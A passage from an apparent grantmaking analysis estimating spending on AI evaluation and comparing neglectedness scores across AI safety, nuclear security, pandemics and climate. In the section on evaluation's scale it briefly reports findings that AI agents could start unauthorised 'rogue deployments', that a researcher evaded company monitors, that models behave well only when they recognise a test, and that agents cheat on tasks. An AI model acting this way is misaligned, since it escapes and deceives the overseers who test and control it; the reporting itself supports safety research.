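Evaluators need computing power to run the models they test, and some get it free. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. The value of this in-kind gift does not appear in METR's reported expenses.

IFP's cost model sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $5.7 million of the $84 million budget. Epoch AI's share seems similar, since it received $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and about $10 million in grants the year before. Neither figure measures the cost of testing inside an AI company, where evaluators can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

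AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but only the cost of the time it uses belongs in its annual spending. The £1.5 billion is the value of shared machines that many researchers will use for years. Adding the full sum would make the field look about ten times richer.

### Estimating what the records leave out

ProPublica has no METR filing for 2025 or 2026. A spreadsheet that treats the blank as zero would imply that METR stopped spending money in the years when it grew. The number of people who work at an organisation usually gives a much better estimate:

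annual spending = number of staff × average salary × ratio of total cost to salary

IFP estimates CAISI's spending at about $350,000 per person by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8. METR's accounts can be used to check this ratio. METR paid about $4.1 million in salaries in 2024, so the same method would put its total spending at $7.3 million, 11% below the actual figure of $8.2 million.

METR's website now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. Those 32 people alone would cost $11 million a year at IFP's rate. An upper estimate is $22.5 million, which assumes 45 people at $500,000 each. The rate is higher because Barnes says METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers. The geometric mean of the two estimates is $16 million, about twice what METR spent in 2024. Apollo Research has around forty people, who would cost $14 million a year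 at IFP's rate.

The method can badly underestimate spending by organisations that do more than pay staff. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Assuming one support worker for every six technical staff, the estimated cost for 100 technical staff is about $41 million, less than half of AISI's actual budget. Grants, computing, contractors and uncounted staff could explain the gap. For a government institute, the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

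The largest gap in the data is AI companies' spending on their own testing. If, for illustration, five companies each employed 20 to 100 evaluators at an annual cost of $600,000 to $1 million per person, including computing, they would spend $60 million to $500 million a year in total.

A second calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. In the earlier example, three large companies put 1% of their spending, or $750 million a year in total, into safety. If 11% of that went to work on dangerous capabilities, matching its share of the papers that Delaney and colleagues examined, the companies would spend about $80 million on it. A topic's share of papers is a poor measure of its share of spending, so the rough agreement is only a reason to think that $60–500 million is a sensible range to try.

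### One list, three totals

How much of this spending counts depends on the definition. Here are three that people might reasonably use.

The narrow definition covers developing new tests for severe risks and researching how to measure those risks. The middle definition adds running such tests on particular models, red-teaming, and independently reviewing companies' risk assessments. The broad definition adds general benchmarks, technical standards, and all other work by organisations whose main job is to evaluate AI.

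The table applies them to nine real items. The percentages are judgements, in steps of 25 percentage points, about how much of each budget fits. Amounts are in millions of dollars per year, for the latest year with a usable figure. "Reported" means an organisation or funder has published the sum, although several of these sums required currency conversion, subtraction or addition.

| Item | Amount | Status | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
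|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 89 | Reported | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| CAISI | 15 | Reported | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Other AI measurement work at NIST | 45 | Reported | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| METR | 16 | Estimated | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Apollo Research | 14 | Estimated | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Epoch AI | 10 | Reported | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| FAR.AI | 15 | Estimated | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| AI Forge, if it makes ten awards | 15 | Estimated | 0% | 25% | 50% |
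| Mercor's fund, if spent in one year | 5 | Reported | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Evaluation inside AI companies | no figure | Missing | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **224** | | **43** | **125** | **202** |
| **Neglectedness score** | | | **6.7** | **5.8** | **5.4** |

The broad total is almost five times the narrow one, a gap of $159 million, or just over 1.3 points. This gap can arise without any arithmetical mistake, because one person may want to know how much the world spends on inventing better tests for dangerous AI, and another how much it spends on organisations that test AI.

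AISI supplies about half of the narrow and middle totals, so the share of its spending that is counted matters more than all the small items together. Its research includes measuring how well AI can assist cyberattacks, which fits the narrow definition, and finding ways to make AI behave as intended, which does not. Counting 50% of its spending as narrow, instead of 25%, would add $22 million to the narrow total and lower the score by almost 0.4 points. Asking AISI for a breakdown is therefore the best use of an analyst's limited time.

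Two careful people could also disagree while using the same definition. Suppose that, under the middle definition, one codes every item 25 percentage points lower than the table and the other codes every item 25 percentage points higher, without going below 0% or above 100%. Their totals would be $69 million and $177 million, which differ by 0.8 points. If their disagreements were random instead, some would cancel out.

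Such a dispute is likely to arise over the NIST row. Someone who took the phrase "measurement science" at face value might count all $45 million as fitting the definition, while someone else might exclude everything that does not mention catastrophic risks. That choice alone changes the middle total from $159 million to $114 million.

Software that sorts grants can do worse, because it often gives each record a single label. Suppose an AI tagger counts the full amount of any item that at least half fits the middle definition of evaluation. It would count AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo and Mercor, for a total of $139 million. This is close to the table's $125 million only because overcounting some items partly offsets leaving out others. If the tagger classified AISI as security because of its name, the total would fall to $50 million. If it labelled everything on the list as evaluation, the total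 would be $224 million.

Better software would not solve the whole problem. Epoch AI's largest grant is described only as "General Support", so neither a person nor a program can tell from the description how much will go to benchmarks. The coder has to estimate the percentage from what the organisation does and record it so that someone else can change it.

The list also counts some money twice, since AISI has funded METR. If AISI's £15 million for grants were all spent in one year and all went to other groups in the table, removing the duplicate $20 million from the middle total would raise the score by less than 0.2 points. Counting the free tokens METR uses would lower the score by 0.1 if they were worth as much as everything else it spends.

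Including company spending could change the score much more. Adding $60 million to the middle total lowers the score from 5.8 to 5.5, while adding $500 million lowers it to 4.4. A donor who wants to support independent evaluators can leave company spending out, as long as the estimate of scale covers only what independent evaluators can do. A company can test its own models more cheaply and with better access than they can, but it has less reason to publish a result that would delay a profitable release.

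### What scale means for evaluation

A vaccine can prevent a death even if nobody reads the trial results. A test of an AI system prevents nothing until someone delays a release, repairs a safeguard, changes a law or takes some other action because of the result. The scale of evaluation is therefore much smaller than the scale of AI risk as a whole:

scale of evaluation = harm at stake × chance that tests reveal a danger in time × chance that someone acts × share of the harm that the action prevents

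Suppose good tests would reveal a danger in time in half the cases where it exists, someone with enough power would act on 40% of those warnings, and the action would prevent 30% of the harm. Solving evaluation completely would then prevent 6% of the harm. Giving evaluation the full scale of AI risk would overrate it by a factor of about 17, or 2.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the narrow and broad definitions.

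The middle total for evaluation spending is about a fifteenth of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026, which seems to give evaluation an advantage over AI safety in general. Whether it has one depends on how often someone would act on a warning. If someone would act on 40% of warnings, evaluation has 6% of the scale of AI safety, and the next dollar does slightly less good there than in AI safety as a whole, assuming both are equally tractable. If someone would act on 80%, the next dollar does almost twice as much good in evaluation. The comparison is rough, partly because three quarters of the evaluation money comes from governments and the $1.85 billion leaves out government programmes, though adding that government money to the larger total would hardly change the result.

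The chance that someone acts on the research deserves as much attention as the spending total. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a useful example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

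Some of the findings suggest a specific fix. The researcher who got past Anthropic's monitors found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A company can use that result to decide what to monitor. Companies and governments still have to work out how to respond to the more general warning that rogue deployments will soon become harder to stop.

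A test result is more likely to lead to action when someone has agreed in advance what the response will be. METR designed a way for companies to tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. But a company can usually rewrite its own policy, so having one doesn't show how often the company will act against its commercial interests.

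Government evaluators have a different route to influence. AISI advises British policymakers and works with companies before they release models. IFP wants CAISI to answer questions such as whether an openly available model would help someone build a biological weapon. It argues that experts brief policymakers too rarely and too generally. If IFP is right, some of any additional evaluation funding should pay for people who can explain the results to officials. The narrow definition would exclude those people, although the tests might achieve little without them.

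Evaluation is also an input to other safety work. An alignment researcher needs a test to find out whether a new training method has made a model more honest, and a company needs one to choose between two monitoring systems. Suppose a better test makes all alignment research 1% more productive by helping researchers drop failed methods sooner. The test is worth as much as an extra $1 million a year of alignment research if the world spends $100 million a year on that research, and $20 million a year if it spends $2 billion.

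Spending on alignment complicates the usual reasoning about neglect because it makes the next dollar of alignment research less valuable but can make a good test more valuable. An analyst who combines the two categories would miss this effect, but separating them creates a risk of counting the same benefit twice. If alignment research gets full credit for a safer model, the test that guided the research can't also get full credit.

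Whether to compare annual or cumulative spending depends partly on how long tests stay useful. IFP expects them to last for many years before they need major updates. If so, past spending still helps today, and a field with a low annual budget may already have most of the tests it needs. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was more pessimistic when he testified to the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Models that recognise a test can behave well only during it, and agents sometimes cheat on the tasks that METR sets them.

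The two views may both be right about different tests. A check for propaganda in a foreign chatbot could work for years, while a test for deception may become useless once the next model can detect it. For work that goes out of date quickly, this year's spending is a better measure of neglect than total spending to date, because little of the earlier work is still useful. A funder who pays for such a test once may get only one year of protection.

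## Ranking fields when the totals are uncertain

Two fields can still be ranked when their spending totals are uncertain, as long as the gap between the fields is larger than the errors in the totals. An analyst can test this by counting the same kinds of money in every field, giving each total a range, and scoring each field at both ends of its range. The analyst then checks which pairs of fields stay in the same order throughout. The table shows the results for private money alone and for all funders.

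| Field | Private money | Neglectedness score | All funders | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $11.7–18.4 billion | 1.5 to 1.9 | $2.0–2.5 trillion | −2.8 to −2.6 |
| Pandemics | $0.5–2 billion | 3.4 to 4.6 | $87–195 billion | −0.6 to 0.1 |
| AI safety | $0.97–1.85 billion | 3.5 to 4.0 | $2.6–17 billion | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Nuclear security | $30–190 million | 5.4 to 7.0 | $1–30 billion | 1.0 to 4.0 |
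| AI evaluation | $17–43 million | 6.7 to 7.5 | $185–625 million | 4.4 to 5.5 |

For climate change, the table counts only philanthropy as private money, because commercial investment would far exceed it. Several of the other ranges are assumptions. The pandemic ranges assume that the estimate of $1 billion from philanthropy could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the estimate of $130 billion from all funders by a factor of 1.5. The nuclear range for all funders runs from well below to well above 80,000 Hours' disputed guess of $10 billion or more. The AI safety range for all funders assumes that three large companies spend 1–20% of their budgets on safety. For AI evaluation, both columns use the middle definition, and the second adds company testing.

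When only private money is counted, eight of the ten pairs of fields keep their order wherever the true totals lie within these ranges. The exceptions are AI safety and pandemics, and nuclear security and AI evaluation. When all funders are counted, only the order of AI safety and nuclear security is uncertain. Seven pairs have the same order in both columns, including all four that involve climate change.

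One of the seven pairs, AI evaluation and AI safety, is trivial. AI evaluation is part of AI safety, so its total must be smaller, and its scale is smaller too. Another, pandemics and nuclear security, disappears when the weighted totals are used, because they are the same for both fields.

The figures also come from different years, 2021 for nuclear philanthropy and 2026 for AI safety. *ITN 201* warns against comparing portions of spending, such as one year or one country, that make up different shares of each field's total. If a search finds 90% of one field's money and 30% of another's, the ratio between them is wrong by a factor of three.

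A total can also go out of date quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of the wealth of the field's main donors is tied to AI. If their giving also fell by 80%, the expected $1.85 billion would shrink to $370 million, the score would rise by 1.4 points, and AI safety would receive less private money than pandemics.

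### The four-point rule

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if its overall score is at least four points higher, a 100-fold difference. It treats a gap of three points (about 30-fold) or less as a close call, and doesn't classify gaps between three and four points.

This rule is reasonable if each score is usually right to within a factor of three, which is optimistic for the scale of a speculative risk. An overall score is the sum of three scores, so comparing two problems involves six. Suppose each has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, or roughly a factor of three. The standard deviation of the gap between the overall scores is then √6, or about 2.4 points. If neither problem looked better beforehand, a four-point gap gives about a 95% chance that the order is right, and a three-point gap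 gives 89%. If the standard deviation of each error is instead two points, or a factor of ten, a four-point gap gives only a 79% chance.

Changes in what an analyst counts can be larger than that:

| Change in what counts | Shift in neglectedness score |
|---|---|
| AI evaluation: narrow or broad definition | 1.3 |
| AI safety: no company spending, or 20% of company budgets | 2.0 |
| US climate programmes: main purpose only, or all | 2.4 |
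| Nuclear security: philanthropy, or all direct spending | 5.0 |
| Pandemics: best-targeted work, or all preparedness | more than 6 |

None of the first three changes can produce a four-point gap alone, but two made in opposite directions can. For example, counting climate programmes broadly and AI safety narrowly could create a gap of 4.4 points between two equally promising fields. The nuclear and pandemic changes can each create a gap this large alone.

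These shifts distort the ranking much less if the estimate of scale changes along with the spending total. The four-point rule guards against bad estimates, but it doesn't help when the scale and spending estimates cover different work.

80,000 Hours' scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. It thinks the true differences are smaller, partly because an extremely high score may be the result of an unnoticed mistake.

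### Measurement errors and choices of definition

Once an analyst has fixed a definition, the remaining doubt about a total is ordinary measurement error, and we can express it as a probability. Spending totals are often log-normal, at least approximately, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. For two such totals, A and B,

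z = (mean log of A − mean log of B) / √(variance of log A + variance of log B)

The chance that A is larger is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% when z is 0, 84% when z is 1 and 98% when z is 2.

We can calculate the inputs from a range if we assume it has a 90% chance of containing the true total. The mean log is halfway between the logs of the two ends, and the standard deviation is the distance between those logs divided by 3.29. For private money, this gives nuclear security a midpoint of $75 million and a standard deviation of 0.24 in base-10 logs. AI evaluation has a midpoint of $27 million and a standard deviation of 0.12. The gap between the mean logs is 0.45, so z is about 1.6 and there is a 95% chance that nuclear security receives more, even though the two ranges overlap.

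The result still depends on where the range came from. Founders Pledge puts nuclear philanthropy at $32 million. If that figure is right to within a factor of 1.5, the chance that nuclear security receives more falls to 67%. The same calculation gives a 74% chance, too low to base a ranking on, that AI safety now receives more private money than pandemics.

The formula also assumes that errors in the two totals are independent. If an analyst has missed gifts from individuals in both fields, both totals are too low, but their ratio may be nearly right. If the analyst knows one field better and so finds a larger share of its money, the ratio makes that field look larger relative to the other than it is.

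A choice of definition needs different treatment, because more evidence about spending would not show which definition is correct. For example, AI safety is practically certain to receive more private money than nuclear security, but the chance that it receives more from all funders combined is only 56%. Giving the two definitions equal weight would produce 78%, which is no use to a donor comparing private giving or a government comparing all spending. The analyst should publish both rankings and explain which decision each one is for.

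### How much better nuclear security would have to be

A break-even calculation shows how much the spending totals matter to a particular choice. Under logarithmic returns, two fields tie when the ratio of their scale × tractability equals the ratio of their budgets. Nuclear security has a larger budget than AI evaluation in most comparisons, so it needs greater scale or tractability to tie.

| Whose money counts | Nuclear security | AI evaluation | Break-even ratio | Range |
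|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private money | $75 million | $27 million | 2.8 | 0.7–11 |
| All funders | $5.5 billion | $340 million | 16 | 1.6–160 |
| All except AI companies | $5.5 billion | $110 million | 50 | 6–430 |

The totals are the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, and the last column compares the low end of one field's range with the high end of the other's. With all funders included, nuclear security's scale × tractability would have to be about 16 times that of AI evaluation for the next dollar to do equal good in each.

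We need estimates of scale to see whether that is plausible. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years and a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. They treat both as events that would kill at least 5 billion people. If perfect evaluation would prevent 6% of the harm from AI, as assumed earlier, solving evaluation would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk, while solving nuclear security would remove 5. Nuclear security therefore has about eight times the scale of AI evaluation.

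On those numbers, nuclear security has to be about twice as tractable as AI evaluation to rank equally when the totals include all funders, but only a third as tractable when they include only private money. Each comparison assumes that the money counted could address the same share of both problems. This is doubtful for private money, because a foundation can pay for AI tests much like a government's but can't guard a government's uranium.

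Someone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe would get a very different answer. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over the century, because humanity would probably recover. On that estimate, nuclear security has a sixth of the scale of AI evaluation. To match AI evaluation, it would have to be 17 times as tractable if only private funding is counted, and nearly 100 times as tractable if all funders are counted. If AI companies' spending is left out, the figure rises to 300 times, which is outside the 100-fold range Kwa considers plausible for most problems.

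Switching between these two measures of scale changes the answer 50-fold, more than any choice about whose money to count. So a donor who is unsure which of these two fields to fund should think about what makes a catastrophe bad before trying to improve the spending data.

The same calculation can test any other uncertain number. If we count spending by all funders and assume equal tractability and the 5% chance of nuclear war, the fields tie when someone acts on 21% of the warnings that AI tests produce. The earlier example assumed 40%. A donor who thinks companies and governments would ignore four out of five warnings should prefer nuclear security.

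*ITN 201* recommends varying several inputs together to match a coherent point of view, instead of one at a time. For example, someone focused on existential catastrophe would use the 0.1% figure, but would also exclude nuclear spending that does little about the worst wars. If that reduces the nuclear total to $1 billion, the required advantage in tractability falls from 300-fold to about 54-fold.

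### Cost-benefit analysis

When spending totals are too uncertain to rank two fields, one alternative is to estimate costs and benefits directly. Shulman and Thornley do this for a ten-year package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

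The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Across 330 million Americans, the package would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing a death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes. It would break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 percentage points.

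This result supports more spending on the package as a whole, but it doesn't rank the three fields. About $300 billion of the itemised costs are for pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. By the same arithmetic, the pandemic measures need to reduce the risk by about 0.046 percentage points to justify their cost, while $10 billion for nuclear security needs to reduce it by only 0.0015 percentage points. Ranking the fields would require estimates of how much each part of the package reduces the risk.

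Those estimates are the weak point of the method. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large set of worlds that fit our current evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That judgment is no easier to check than a tractability score. Their evidence is better for pandemics, because smaller ones have happened. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

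Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending,

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a value of life equal to 180 years of average consumption, based on $10 million per American. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. His full model's central estimate is 15.8% of national income each year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations.

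Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, such as a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of US national income is more than $310 billion a year, which is about 170 times what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

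To find out whether any spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies three numbers:

share of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate × years until the danger × value of eliminating all the removable risk

His central values are 0.5, 10 years and 0.6 of a year's income, and their product is 3. This product is roughly the benefit of the first dollar divided by its cost, so spending is worthwhile when the product is above 1. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best level of spending would be zero. Analysts could calculate the same product for nuclear war or pandemics and compare the results.

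However, such a comparison would leave out most of what a neglectedness score measures. In Jones's model, returns diminish only when spending is large relative to the whole economy. Spending $10 billion a year reduces the value of the next dollar by about 0.2%, far less than logarithmic returns would imply. Nobody has data on what the first few billion dollars do to extinction risk, so the model is better for arguing that a government spends far too little than for choosing between two fields with small budgets.

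### Estimating projects directly

Donors rarely fund a whole field. *Evaluation Frameworks* (Dickens 2016) argues that people mostly choose between interventions, such as deworming children or lobbying for an immigration bill, whereas the three factors describe problems. Dickens would use the factors for a rough overview, then estimate what more money would do for particular interventions. When he donated to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group, he estimated its past impact, judged the strength of the evidence, and considered whether new donations would achieve as much as earlier ones had.

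Dickens adjusts each estimate for the strength of its evidence, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose a donor initially assumes that any project is about as good as their usual grants. A rough calculation suggests that one project is 100 times better. If the calculation is only as reliable as the initial assumption, the best guess is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or 10 times better. Stronger evidence suggests that another project is 20 times better. If that evidence gets 80% of the weight, the best guess is 20^0.8, or about 11 times better, so the second project ranks slightly ahead.

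80,000 Hours replied that donors fund organisations, which may change their plans or discover better interventions. An organisation in a promising field has better alternatives if its first plan fails. Donors who stay in one field also build knowledge and contacts that they would not get from funding unrelated projects. These are good reasons to choose a field before choosing a career or hiring specialist grantmakers, but they matter less for a single grant to a project with a clear plan.

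*Should you still use the ITN framework?* makes a related case for Fermi estimates, rough calculations from a few guessed quantities, because they let outsiders see and challenge the facts behind a ranking. *ITN 201* suggests starting from the inputs that are easiest to check and building the calculation around them. It also warns that a long chain of guesses can turn the author's existing opinion into a number without adding evidence.

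For a particular grant, a funder can forecast how likely the same result is at several budgets. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* does this for AIFP, the group that published *AI 2027*. One forecast is whether official sources will cite AIFP's new work at least twice. As a hypothetical example, if the chance were 20% with a $1 million budget and 26% with $2 million, the second million would raise the chance by six percentage points.

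Such a forecast can be checked later only because it is narrow. FutureSearch counts material released after 1 August 2026, so citations of the group's two best-known reports don't qualify. A donor still has to decide how much good an official citation does. The donor would also need a comparable forecast for the other field, and a forecast for a laboratory that monitors waste water for new viruses would cover quite different results.

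When we look back at earlier grants, it is easy to pick only the winners. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* points to the $143,000 that Manifund gave in August 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few such successes can prove the value of its programme. But to estimate the value of its next dollar, we would need the results of all its grants, including the failures. The $160 million is evidence that another funder was impressed, but it doesn't measure how much the research reduced any risk.

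It is also possible to ask several groups in each field what they would do with another $1 million. The answers are most useful if every group gets the same questions:

- What would you do with the next $1 million, and with the $1 million after that?
- What would you stop doing if you lost $1 million?
- What did your most recent extra $1 million pay for, and what came of it?
- Who else would probably pay for this work if we didn't?

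Asking groups what they would cut first is a useful check, because they have a reason to exaggerate what new money would achieve. If a group would cut a conference first, its next $1 million may not be as valuable as its best project suggests. Asking takes little time, but the answers can't show the value of work that nobody has started, so this method favours fields that already have capable organisations. Comparing an arms control briefing with a new test for AI deception also requires converting the answers into a common unit.

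### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

A field with a large total can include an approach that receives almost nothing. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends measuring the neglectedness of solutions instead of problems. Its best example is food production after a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and cause a famine, but only a small fraction of nuclear spending goes to preparing for that famine.

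This example also shows how to measure scale and spending for the same problem. *ITN 201* suggests defining the problem as reducing the harm from a nuclear winter, given that a large nuclear exchange has happened. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation, though Shulman thinks this kind of nuclear winter is less likely. With a 5% chance of war over a century, that averages 2.75 million expected deaths a year. If new food sources could save 1% of those people, solving the problem would save about 27,500 lives a year in expectation. An analyst can compare that number with spending on emergency food research alone.

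Another of the post's examples failed when a commenter checked it, because the money was under another heading. The post described protecting rainforests as a neglected response to climate change that only a few organisations worked on. The commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions, and that conservation philanthropy may be larger than all climate philanthropy.

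In *Climate stabilization a draft ITN update*, a May 2026 post, a group of policy practitioners argues that governments have almost no capacity to stabilise the Earth's natural systems, because climate policy focuses on cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Here again, an analyst should search the budgets of polar research, oceanography and forestry for this work before accepting a low total.

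A solution may also lack funding because other solutions work better. One commenter, who works in biotechnology, describes a company that makes sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. The company has almost no competitors among makers of that type of sensor, but a great many among companies that sell tests for the same purpose.

People disagree about how much a good choice of solution can make up for a poor choice of problem. One commenter on the post attributes most of the advantage of malaria nets to the fact that they help very poor people. By this account, giving poor people cash does about 100 times as much good as spending by people in rich countries, and nets do at least 1,000 times as much. The choice of problem then accounts for a factor of 100 and the choice of solution for a factor of ten. Another commenter cites differences of about 100-fold between health programmes within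 poor countries. If that is typical, the best solution in a crowded field can easily beat an average one in a neglected field, and a four-point gap between two fields is no reason to ignore the lower-scoring one.

### What a published ranking should disclose

Readers can check a ranking only if its authors publish the choices behind it. The most important are:

- the definition of each field, with examples of borderline work that the authors counted or left out
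- whose money counts, for which year, and whether the figures are budgets, awards or payments
- a range for each total, with guesses marked as guesses
- the definition of scale, and how it matches the work in the spending total
- the assumed return curve and the source of each tractability estimate
- a separate ranking for each reasonable definition, with a note of which pairs change order
- the break-even ratio for the closest pairs
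- any field in which the authors work, make grants or raise money
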